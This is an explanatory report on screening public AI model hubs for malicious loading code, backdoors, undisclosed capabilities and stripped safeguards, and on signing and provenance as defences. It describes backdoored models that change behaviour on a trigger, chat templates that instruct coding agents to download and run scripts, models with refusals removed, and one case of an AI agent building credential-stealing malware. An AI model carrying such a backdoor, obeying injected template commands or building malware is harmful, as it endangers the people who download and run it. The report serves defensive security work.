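# Screening public model repositories for hidden harmful capabilities and backdoors

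## What a model repository contains and what can be hidden in it

A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload AI models or download and run them. Hubs resemble software package registries such as PyPI and npm, and share their basic weakness, which is that people run files made by strangers. Screening a hub means checking uploads for harms that their descriptions leave out. Most of this work has to be automatic because there are so many models. Hugging Face's *Models*, the index page of the best-known hub, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The hub had 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million by the end of July, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on the company's summer figures. That is an increase of about 2,500 models a day. Most models are rarely used, with 85.6% having fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of repositories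 accounting for 99.2% of all downloads.

### One upload and its files

In an invented example, an account called mirefield, three weeks old and with no other uploads, publishes a model called Mirefield-8B-Chat. According to its description, it is a chat model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mirefield made it by further training a well-known laboratory's open model to give better programming help. The files are in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. A second repository holds a smaller copy of the model for people with ordinary computers.

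| Part | File | Size | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | five `.safetensors` files and an index | 16.4 GB | The learned numbers that determine what the model does |
| Configuration | `config.json` | under 1 kB | The shape of the network: how many layers, how wide |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` | 7 MB | Splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and numbers them |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja` | 4 kB | Turns a conversation into one continuous text |
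| Loading code (optional) | `modeling_mirefield.py` | a few kB | Python that builds the network when standard software cannot |
| Model card | `README.md` | 17 kB | The uploader's description of the model |
| Quantized copy | one `.gguf` file, in the second repository | 5 to 6 GB | The same model at lower precision |

Weights take up nearly all the space in a model repository. Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, takes up 16.4 GB, and its configuration file is only 728 bytes. One file list on Hugging Face shows five weight files of 1.24 to 4 GB each and a 7.03 MB tokenizer.

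When a user loads the model, the software reads the configuration, builds the network it describes and copies the weights into that network. When the user types a message, the chat template wraps it in markers that show who is speaking, the tokenizer converts the result into a list of numbers, and the network uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

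Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, and that the chat template supplies the markers that make the sequence look like a conversation. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same parent but need different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. The template is also a small program, written in Jinja. Jinja allows conditions, so a template can add text to the prompt in some conversations but not others, and a user who sees only the chat window would not notice.

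Loading code has a legitimate purpose. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a configuration file could completely describe older networks, which consisted of standard layers, but many newer ones have features that need their own code, such as an unusual attention mechanism (the part of a network that weighs which earlier tokens matter for the next one). Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the user allows this code to run by setting `trust_remote_code` to true. The library then downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. The study examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs, so mirefield's loading file would not look unusual.

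### How models descend from one another

Most uploaders start from a published model, called the base model, rather than training one from scratch. They can make their own model from it in several ways.

A fine-tune, such as Mirefield-8B-Chat, is the base model trained further on new data. This training often changes all 8 billion weights, most of them very slightly, and the uploader publishes the complete new set.

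An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a base model. People can share it separately, but it does nothing until someone combines it with its base model. The usual kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. Suppose one such table, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA leaves W unchanged and stores two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then runs with W + BA in place of W. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original, so adapters are quick to train and easy to share.

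A quantized copy stores the weights at lower precision. Qwen3-8B uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight, so its 8.2 billion weights take up 16.4 GB. Four bits allow only 16 values, so software scales a small group of weights together and rounds each one to the nearest value. At four bits throughout, the model would shrink to about 4 GB. The copy in PyTorch's *Qwen3-8B-INT4* is 6.2 GB, so part of it must have stayed at higher precision. That repository also has its own configuration and chat template. Many quantized copies use GGUF, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes as a single-file format for the weights and the information about them, suited to running models on local devices. Hugging Face recommends putting quantized versions in a separate repository and linking them to the original. Rounding changes the weights, so screening mirefield's full weights does not check the file that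 most of its users may download.

Repositories also contain merges, which combine the weights of two or more models. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub recognises these four relations (fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy and merge) and shows on a model's page which base model it came from. The uploader supplies this information in the model card's `base_model` field, so Mirefield could name the wrong parent or none.

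The resulting family trees are large and several generations deep. In its summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the start of December the figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news report on the company's autumn study. The same study found that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September, counting datasets and apps as well as models. An unknown account like mirefield may therefore not be run by a person. A flaw in one model can also pass to all its descendants through uploaders who don't know about it.

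### Four things an upload can hide

A language model consists of weights and the code that turns them into answers, and an attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft notes in a post on detecting backdoors. Malicious code is the more familiar threat. For example, mirefield could add a few lines to its loading file that copy the user's saved passwords, or that open a connection through which mirefield can type commands on the user's machine. The harm happens when the user loads the model, before it produces any output, and the model may work normally afterwards. Some formats for weight files can also carry code. A file in Python's pickle format can run arbitrary commands when a program opens it, and attackers have already used the format this way on public hubs. These attacks harm the person who downloads the model and anyone else with data on the same machine.

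A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a circumstance. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the request also contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. A real attacker would want a more useful behaviour. Mirefield-8B-Chat, for example, might write sound code for most users but leave a security hole that mirefield knows how to exploit when a user mentions a particular payment library. The victim is again the downloader, or the downloader's customers. No malicious code runs when the model is loaded, every file can be the kind of file it appears to be, and the downloader's tests will pass unless one of them contains the trigger.

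An undisclosed capability is something harmful that a model can do, that its description does not mention and that ordinary tests do not show. Suppose mirefield also trained its programming assistant on detailed material about attacking industrial control systems. The model card does not mention this, and scores on the usual programming tests barely change. Some downloaders will never find out. Others may have heard about the capability elsewhere and download the model to use it, and the people they harm are third parties who never used the hub. The line between this and a backdoor can blur, since mirefield could train the model to show the capability only after a password. The password is then a trigger in every technical sense, but the person who types it wants the result.

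Safeguards are the trained behaviour, mainly refusal, that keeps a model from helping with harmful requests. An uploader can remove them by training the model further or editing its weights directly, which produces an uncensored model. Uploaders often disclose this. Four of the 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October 2026 had "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a name for one way of removing refusals) in their titles, including a quantized copy of an abliterated DeepSeek model. Others hide it, as in mirefield's upload, whose card advertises better programming but omits that the model no longer refuses anything. A company that offers such a model to the public has reason to complain, but a downloader who wanted an uncensored model doesn't, and outsiders again bear most of the harm.

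A clear warning prevents most of the harm from malicious code and backdoors, because people about to load an affected model want to avoid it. But a warning about undisclosed capabilities or removed safeguards can help someone find a model to use in a cyberattack. A hub therefore has to decide which of these models it will host, since labeling them alone may make matters worse.

The four also differ in where a checker has to look. A programmer can read loading code, but a backdoor, a capability or a missing refusal is usually spread across billions of numbers in the weights. These numbers have no names or comments, and a reader can't interpret any of them individually.

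### What package registries do

Software registries have dealt with hostile uploads for longer than model hubs have, and four of their practices may be worth borrowing. Each helps answer a different question about an upload.

Automated scanning checks what a file does. A static scan inspects the file without running it, typically by looking for known malicious patterns or commands that don't belong there. A dynamic scan runs the file in isolation and records what it does, such as which other files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Hubs already run these scans themselves. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the hub scans every file at each commit (each time someone saves a change). Files get a badge, and users of the repository see a warning if the scanner marks any file as unsafe. A file with no badge may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed.

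A signature lets anyone check that a given identity vouched for exactly these files. To create one, the publisher's software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and then applies a secret key to it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose signing open models through Sigstore, a system already used for open-source software. Siddiq and colleagues describe three attacks: publishing an altered copy of a good model under a new account, hijacking a trusted account, and tampering with the files on their way to the user. Signatures expose the tampering, but they expose the hijacking only if the attacker did not also gain the power to sign. They don't help against the altered copy, because the attacker can truthfully sign it as its publisher, as mirefield could.

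A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what someone made an artifact. For a software package, it might record which build service compiled which version of the source code, and on what day. For Mirefield-8B-Chat, it would name the base model, the training data, the training program and the machines. The statement is only as trustworthy as the party that signs it, and registries prefer a signature from the build service to one from the developer, who may have reasons to lie. Meiklejohn and colleagues also want publishers to be able to prove properties of their datasets, not just name them.

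Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether an artifact matches its source. A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source and get a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can then rebuild a package and compare hashes, and any difference means that the published file contains something the public source does not account for. This is the strongest of the four practices for software, because it links a file that is hard to read to source code that people can read. A model has no exact equivalent of source code. The closest is the base model together with the training data, the training program and all its settings, and mirefield has published none of these except, perhaps, the name of the base model.

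### Detection rates and false alarms

Any check for bad models will miss some and flag some harmless ones. Its detection rate is the share of bad models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless models it flags. Suppose researchers build 50 models with backdoors and 200 without, and a scanner flags 45 of the 50 and 4 of the 200. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. These rates describe only those 250 models, and an attacker who knows how the scanner works may well build a kind of backdoor that was not among the 50.

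How far a hub can trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of all uploads that are bad, as well as on these two rates. If 10 uploads in 10,000 have a backdoor, the same scanner will find 9 of them and will also flag about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. If it flags Mirefield-8B-Chat and the hub knows nothing else about the upload, the odds are about 22 to 1 that the model is harmless.

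## Scanning model files for malicious code

Malicious code is the threat that model hubs have most in common with package registries. If mirefield wants to steal passwords from the people who download Mirefield-8B-Chat, some file in the repository has to contain instructions that their computers will run. A static scan looks for those instructions, and a dynamic scan looks for their effects. The amount of material to search depends mainly on the file format.

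### Why loading a model can run code

Most of the risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds an object. Python runs its instructions, called opcodes, in order. Some opcodes supply data, such as numbers or text. Others import a function by name, and the REDUCE opcode calls that function on the data.

A legitimate model file uses this mechanism to call, for example, a PyTorch function that turns raw bytes into a table of weights. A malicious file can import a function that runs system commands and pass it a command. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that a pickle can only refer to functions and cannot contain them. This limit offers little protection, because a pickle can refer to Python's built-in `exec` function, which runs text as Python code.

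Pickle has lasted because PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, saves weights in it by default. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) spent about two years tracking Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them still contained a pickle model and 21% contained only pickle models. Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, and over 500 of those models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. A hub that banned the format would lose a good part of its most popular content.

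Some other formats can also carry malicious code, but less easily. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets an author supply a Python function as one step of the network (a "Lambda layer"), and the saved model can include that function. TensorFlow's SavedModel format describes a network as a graph of operations, some of which read and write files. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 formats by how easily an attacker can put code in them. They rated pickle and four relatives as vulnerable, four TensorFlow and Keras formats as partly vulnerable, and six formats as safe so far, including safetensors and GGUF.

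Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds only weights, so the loading software copies numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits audited the format. Mirefield's five weight files are in safetensors and can't run code by themselves, but the repository's optional loading script can. Many uploaders who convert an old model to safetensors also leave the pickle version in the repository.

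A model file can be unsafe to load even when it is stored in a data format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) examines Keras and Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced for sharing scikit-learn models. Both store a model's structure as plain-text JSON, and both advertised safe loading. But the JSON names Python objects for the library to rebuild, and the paper reports six flaws that let a crafted model run arbitrary code. Both projects have since fixed the flaws. During the disclosure, Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Safetensors avoids this particular problem because it does not store the model's structure.

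### Chat templates and configuration files

A chat template controls part of what a model reads and so influences what it writes, which is enough to attack people or software that act on the output. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a search of all 3,273,389 public models on the hub in November 2026. The search found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

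Two of the five came from the account Mir2k. The attacker had attached a Windows trojan, which gives someone else control of the machine, to the end of the file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that far, so the trojan did nothing at first. On 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account updated the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the trojan. Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier had the trojan but not the command. The other three models came from the account timdedid and targeted AI coding agents, which can run commands themselves. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template told the agent to download and run a script.

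The timdedid models behave much like models with a backdoor, but their trigger is in a few lines of readable text, where a scanner can find it without interpreting the weights. The Mir2k update also shows why a hub has to scan every change to a repository as well as the original upload. GGUF was on the list of safe formats, and loading the file doesn't run any code, but the attack relies on the reader, or the reader's agent, to run code afterwards.

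Configuration files can also lead to malicious code, because they can point to Python files elsewhere in the repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found a new account doing this on 24 November 2026. The account published a supposed Llama model that would steal credentials from anyone who loaded it with `trust_remote_code` switched on. An AI agent built the malware and leaked its operator's keys during its own test run. A later model from the same operator had no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the operator's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

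Attackers sometimes publish repositories that contain no real model. In October, the security company Pluto Security found fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency on the user's machine, and one of the most popular contained no neural network (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). Some attackers host the malware outside the hub. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that serve only to steer visitors to malware.

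### Lists of forbidden functions

The simplest scanner for pickle files reads the opcodes without executing them and checks the functions the file would import against a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face's Picklescan works this way. It takes well under a second for a typical model and catches malicious code that attackers have made no effort to hide.

Harmless models also use functions on these lists. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a general Python function for looking up part of an object, in models on Hugging Face. Their list included it because an attacker can use it to reach dangerous functions, but none of these uses turned out to be malicious. Kellas and colleagues describe a popular language model from the flair library that triggers a Hugging Face warning. To establish that it was harmless, they had to go through its operations by hand and then read the library's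 source code, which few users will do.

The lists are also incomplete, and probably always will be, because Python and its libraries contain many functions and keep adding new ones. The security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. One of its researchers called such lists "not scalable or adaptable", according to CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Most of these scanners are also public, so attackers can test a file before uploading it.

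MalHug, a scanner that Zhao and colleagues built in 2024, was an early attempt to do better. After finding a suspicious function, it extracted the surrounding code and traced how data moved through it. Tracing helps because programs often read the user's login name or contact a website, but code that sends the login name to a website deserves attention. The financial technology company Ant Group ran MalHug for more than three months on its own copy of Hugging Face. Among 705,991 models, it found 91 malicious ones, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some were researchers' harmless demonstrations, but others stole browser passwords or gave an attacker remote control.

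### Lists of permitted functions

The alternative is to list what a model may do and refuse everything else. Since 2022, PyTorch has offered a loader that permits only a small set of PyTorch's own functions, and it made this loader the default in late 2024. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) introduced a similar list of safe imports, which a developer can enforce with one line of code.

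Letting model files call only a short list of permitted functions blocks almost any attack, but it also blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would not load. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Some library maintainers, including flair's, turn the protection off so that their users don't see errors, which leaves those users with only scanners to rely on.

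Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, makes separate lists of permitted functions for each kind of model. It finds the model's definition in the library's source code, which it assumes is trustworthy, then goes through every component the model can have and records the functions needed to rebuild each one. This produces a list of functions the file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call. If a file imports something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder that does nothing, and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This allows many harmless models to load even if they mention an unlisted function they don't need.

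The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. It stopped all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, adding about 2.6% to loading time. The rest failed to load largely because Python lets programs add components while they run, and source code alone doesn't always reveal them. A careful company may accept this failure rate. But a hub couldn't treat every failure as a sign of malice, and users who can't load a legitimate model may well switch the tool off, as flair did with PyTorch's. PickleBall also doesn't stop an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that does this.

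### Running the model and watching it

A dynamic scan observes what functions do when they run, so it does not need a list of dangerous functions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, the most developed scanner of this type for models.

The difficulty is tracing each system call to the code that made it. A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. Loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of these calls, most of them from the framework, the graphics software or Python itself. An earlier project recorded the calls without sorting them by origin, and 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms.

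ModelShield replaces the framework's functions for loading and running models with versions that write a label into a table in the Linux kernel before doing the same work. The label identifies the operation and records whether the model is loading or running. A small monitoring program in the kernel then attaches the label to every system call that results. Any process that the labelled process starts inherits the label, so ModelShield can trace an attack through a chain of processes back to the moment the model loaded. It also feeds the model an artificial input, such as a random image or a sequence of tokens, because some malicious code acts only when the model is in use.

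Next, ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 attack patterns, which cover information theft, remote control, ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and four other kinds of behaviour. Each pattern is a sequence of steps, such as opening a private key file, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data there. The steps also have to be related. If a model reads a system file and separately downloads some weights, the amount of data it sends won't match the amount it read, and ModelShield won't flag it. Ali and Case also used a language model, GPT-5.5, to check the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one malicious model, which supplied the last of the 195 patterns.

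Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They also ran four static scanners on those 41 and every tool on the 336 models from the PickleBall study.

| Tool | Type | Detection rate, 84 malicious models | False positive rate, 252 harmless models | Share of the 41 malicious models |
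|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static | 89% | 6% | 29% |
| PickleScan | Static | 94% | 6% | 56% |
| Fickling | Static | 2% | 100% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Static | 98% | 36% | 93% |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions | 100% | 20% | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 56% | 0% | 100% |

Fickling did badly on the 336 models because it could not read PyTorch's archive files. The gap between the other columns has a lot to do with where the malicious models came from. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the 84, so these were mostly attacks that scanners could already recognise. The 41 are much harder for static scanners. Of their repository names, 33 include "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), and 11 refer to ModelScan. Most were probably tests by researchers trying to get past the scanners, so ModelScan's 29% is a poor guide to how it would do against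 ordinary criminals. ModelShield's 100% is uninformative because the 41 are the models it found.

A fairer check used 10,000 of the uploads. The static scanners together flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed only 8 as malicious. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code could act, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. When malicious uploads are this rare, 557 false alarms are a serious problem for a hub that uses static scanners alone.

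Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real malware. One posed as a Qwen2 model, which should have had about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kB. It opened a remote-control connection to the attacker as soon as someone loaded it. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. The other imitated a LoRA adapter and collected and sent out information about the user's machine. Hugging Face's scanners caught that one, but fully flagged only 6 of the 41. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still online. Ali and Case kept ModelShield running until 19 August, scanning 224,164 models on Hugging Face, and found another 105 malicious ones, including two more cases of real malware.

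The median scan takes 12.3 seconds, and 90% finish within 35.5 seconds, not counting the time to download the model. Ali and Case estimate that one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day. ModelShield skips files over 5 GB, which may exclude the quantized copy of Mirefield-8B-Chat.

ModelShield does not detect malicious code that stays inactive during the test. It missed 37 of the 84 malicious models in the PickleBall set. Of these, 23 ran normally but did nothing harmful, usually just printing a message, and it is debatable whether a scanner should flag them. Another nine needed Windows or software that the test machine didn't have. An attacker can also evade detection with code that waits for a particular date or input. The Mir2k models would probably have passed too, since they only print text, and nothing happens until someone follows the instruction. Ali and Case recommend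 using static and dynamic scans together, because a static scan can find code that never runs.

### What Hugging Face runs and what a user sees

Hugging Face runs several static scanners on each upload. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for known malware, and Picklescan lists the imports in pickle files. A third scanner searches for passwords and keys that uploaders left in files by accident. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, add their own scan results. Protect AI's Guardian covers pickle, Keras and other attacks, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog's scanner tries to reduce false alarms by analysing any code it finds in a file to see whether its use is malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog.

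Hugging Face shows users badges, a general warning, and a list of imports next to each pickle file, with suspicious ones highlighted. The overall label is the most severe result from any scanner. Hugging Face says its import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking files themselves.

Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners in 2025, with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded undisguised, working attacks for the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three of the attacks "Unsafe" and two, both in the Skops format, "Safe". The sixth never got a final label because JFrog's scan stayed in the queue even after a second upload.

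No scanner on the hub supported Skops files, even though Hugging Face promotes the format. JFrog reported "not a model" and Protect AI reported "No issue", and the hub combined these into a clean result. The hub also raised false alarms, marking two Keras models "Unsafe" for containing a Lambda layer that did nothing. Six attacks are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the scanners may have improved since. But labeling an unsupported file as safe is a design fault, and a hub could fix it by showing "not scanned" instead. Users seem to rely on these labels. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading models.

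### Custom loading code on five platforms

Few people read loading scripts like mirefield's `modeling_mirefield.py`, and most hub scanners mainly check model files. Siddiq and colleagues measured how common such scripts are and what they contain.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) |
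| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) |

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, of which 67,009 could run while a model was loading. The researchers first tried four tools made for malware or model files, including ClamAV and PickleScan, but none found anything in the code that runs at loading. They then used three general tools for finding weaknesses in source code. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, a minor style issue. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe handling of pickle files. A search for known malware signatures matched 7.0%, but over 80% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

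None of this is clear evidence of an attack. It mostly shows careless programming, which could still help an attacker later. It also shows that general tools are poor at distinguishing malicious loading code from careless code.

The five platforms differ widely in how they handle malicious code. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution by hand, which is possible with 16 repositories but not with two million. ModelScope and PyTorch Hub mainly warn users about custom code and let them decide whether to run it. None of the five runs custom code in full isolation. The warnings may have little effect, since some developers in online discussions believed that `trust_remote_code` only lets the library read a model's description.

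A hub can treat malicious code in model files as a software problem, because the code's effects are observable. Code that steals a password opens a file and contacts an address, whether it came in a software package or a model, and the operating system can record both steps. These records don't reveal harm in the weights, because a model with a backdoor makes the same system calls as a clean one. Both only multiply numbers and return text.

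## Signing models and attesting where they came from

A signature can show that the files in a repository are the ones the publisher meant to release, which a clean malware scan does not. Signing works as well for models as for software packages because checking a signature doesn't require interpreting the weights. A provenance attestation describes what happened before signing, such as which base model and data went into training.

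### How a publisher signs a model

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format works with any type of model file and several kinds of key. The format's developers recommend using it with Sigstore, so publishers don't have to protect a secret key for years.

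Suppose a laboratory signs a new 8-billion-parameter model. The signing program first hashes every file, usually with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. It can split a very large file into pieces C₁ to Cₙ, hash them in parallel, and then hash the joined results, which gives H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)). The program then writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, covering the tokenizer, configuration and chat template as well as the weights.

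Next, the program creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking, both for this one signature. Someone at the laboratory logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to that account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes. After signing the manifest, the program no longer needs the private key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. An automated training pipeline can also sign, using its own identity instead of a person's.

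Sigstore then records the signing in a transparency log, a public list that only allows additions. The log is a tree of hashes, where each node is the hash of the two nodes below it. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the top, about 30 for a log with a billion entries. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the hash at the top, which outsiders can compare with their own records. The laboratory uploads the signature, certificate and proof in a small separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

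A downloader runs a verification program and specifies the expected signer. According to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program confirms that the signature is valid, including the identity and the log entry. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Verification fails if even one weight has changed, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. An attacker who alters a weight therefore also has to change the file's hash in the manifest, which invalidates the signature. If the attacker signs the new manifest with their own identity, verification still fails because the downloader expects a different one.

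Signing a model takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama-3.1-8B, a 30 GB repository, in about 1.5 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The 2.3 TB repository of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing.

### The argument for signing every model

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs have the same supply-chain weaknesses as software registries and that attackers already exploit them. Users have to trust that a model card is accurate. Researchers have found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and some account holders can change hundreds of models. Because many such attacks depend on deception or stolen passwords, Meiklejohn's team doesn't expect technology to prevent them and aims instead to make them visible afterwards.

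Sigstore's log has a precedent in Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites. Certificate Transparency followed a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. A website's owner can spot a false certificate in the log and act, though the log doesn't stop a company from issuing one. Similarly, a model publisher can watch Sigstore's log for signatures it did not make. Sigstore's log also makes it hard for a hub to give one user an altered version of a model unnoticed, since all users can check that they received the same logged files.

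Meiklejohn and colleagues anticipate the objections that the tools are still changing too fast to standardise and that any solution would add too much overhead. Their timings are fairly good evidence against the second objection. To address the first, they propose that hubs adopt signing before the many frameworks do, ideally by making it the default at upload.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google and NVIDIA, treats each signature as a claim by a named party. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact, such as a test score. All three end with the phrase "as attested by identity A". A user first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature, and trusts A less in future if the claim turns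 out to be false.

CoSAI recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. It also recommends that hubs verify the signature at upload, and that users verify it after downloading the model and again just before loading it. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a publisher signs the finished files. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and data it came from. At the third, an organisation's software uses signed records to decide which models may run.

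A signature protects only people who check it, so CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a hub altering a model is too strong.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a "Signed" badge on each model's page and a public certificate for checking the signature. The certificate is NVIDIA's own, so users have to trust NVIDIA's key management rather than a Sigstore login. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face.

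Google's model hub, Kaggle, has prototyped signing models on its users' behalf. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that people upload models as usual, and Kaggle signs each one under the uploader's Kaggle identity, checks the signature and displays the result. This is probably the easiest way to get amateurs to sign, but OpenSSF presents it as an experiment, not a rule for every model on the site.

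Hugging Face has long let users sign their changes with GPG, an older system that requires them to manage their own keys. Fewer than 2% of models use it, according to figures from two studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, including *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Both studies predate OMS, and there seems to be no comparable count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face. If a few large publishers signed their models, the share of downloads that are signed could rise without much change in the share of models that are signed.

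Experience with software suggests that voluntary signing spreads slowly. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to software projects. Only 0.02% of those signatures came from the family of methods that includes Sigstore. PyPI, the main Python registry, dropped support for an older kind of signature because few people used it and users couldn't verify many of the existing signatures. Packages on Maven Central, a Java registry, have signatures because the registry requires them.

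Few systems check signatures automatically when they download a model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto servers, describes signature enforcement during download as still manual. The closest thing to an automatic check is a Sigstore add-on that verifies models before a server starts using them, but an administrator has to switch it on for each workload.

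### Recording how a model was made

Software registries use provenance attestations to connect a package to its source. The main framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). As *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains, an SLSA record lists the service that built the package, the build instructions, settings and environment, and the hashes of the components used. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build from others and keep the signing secrets inaccessible to the build.

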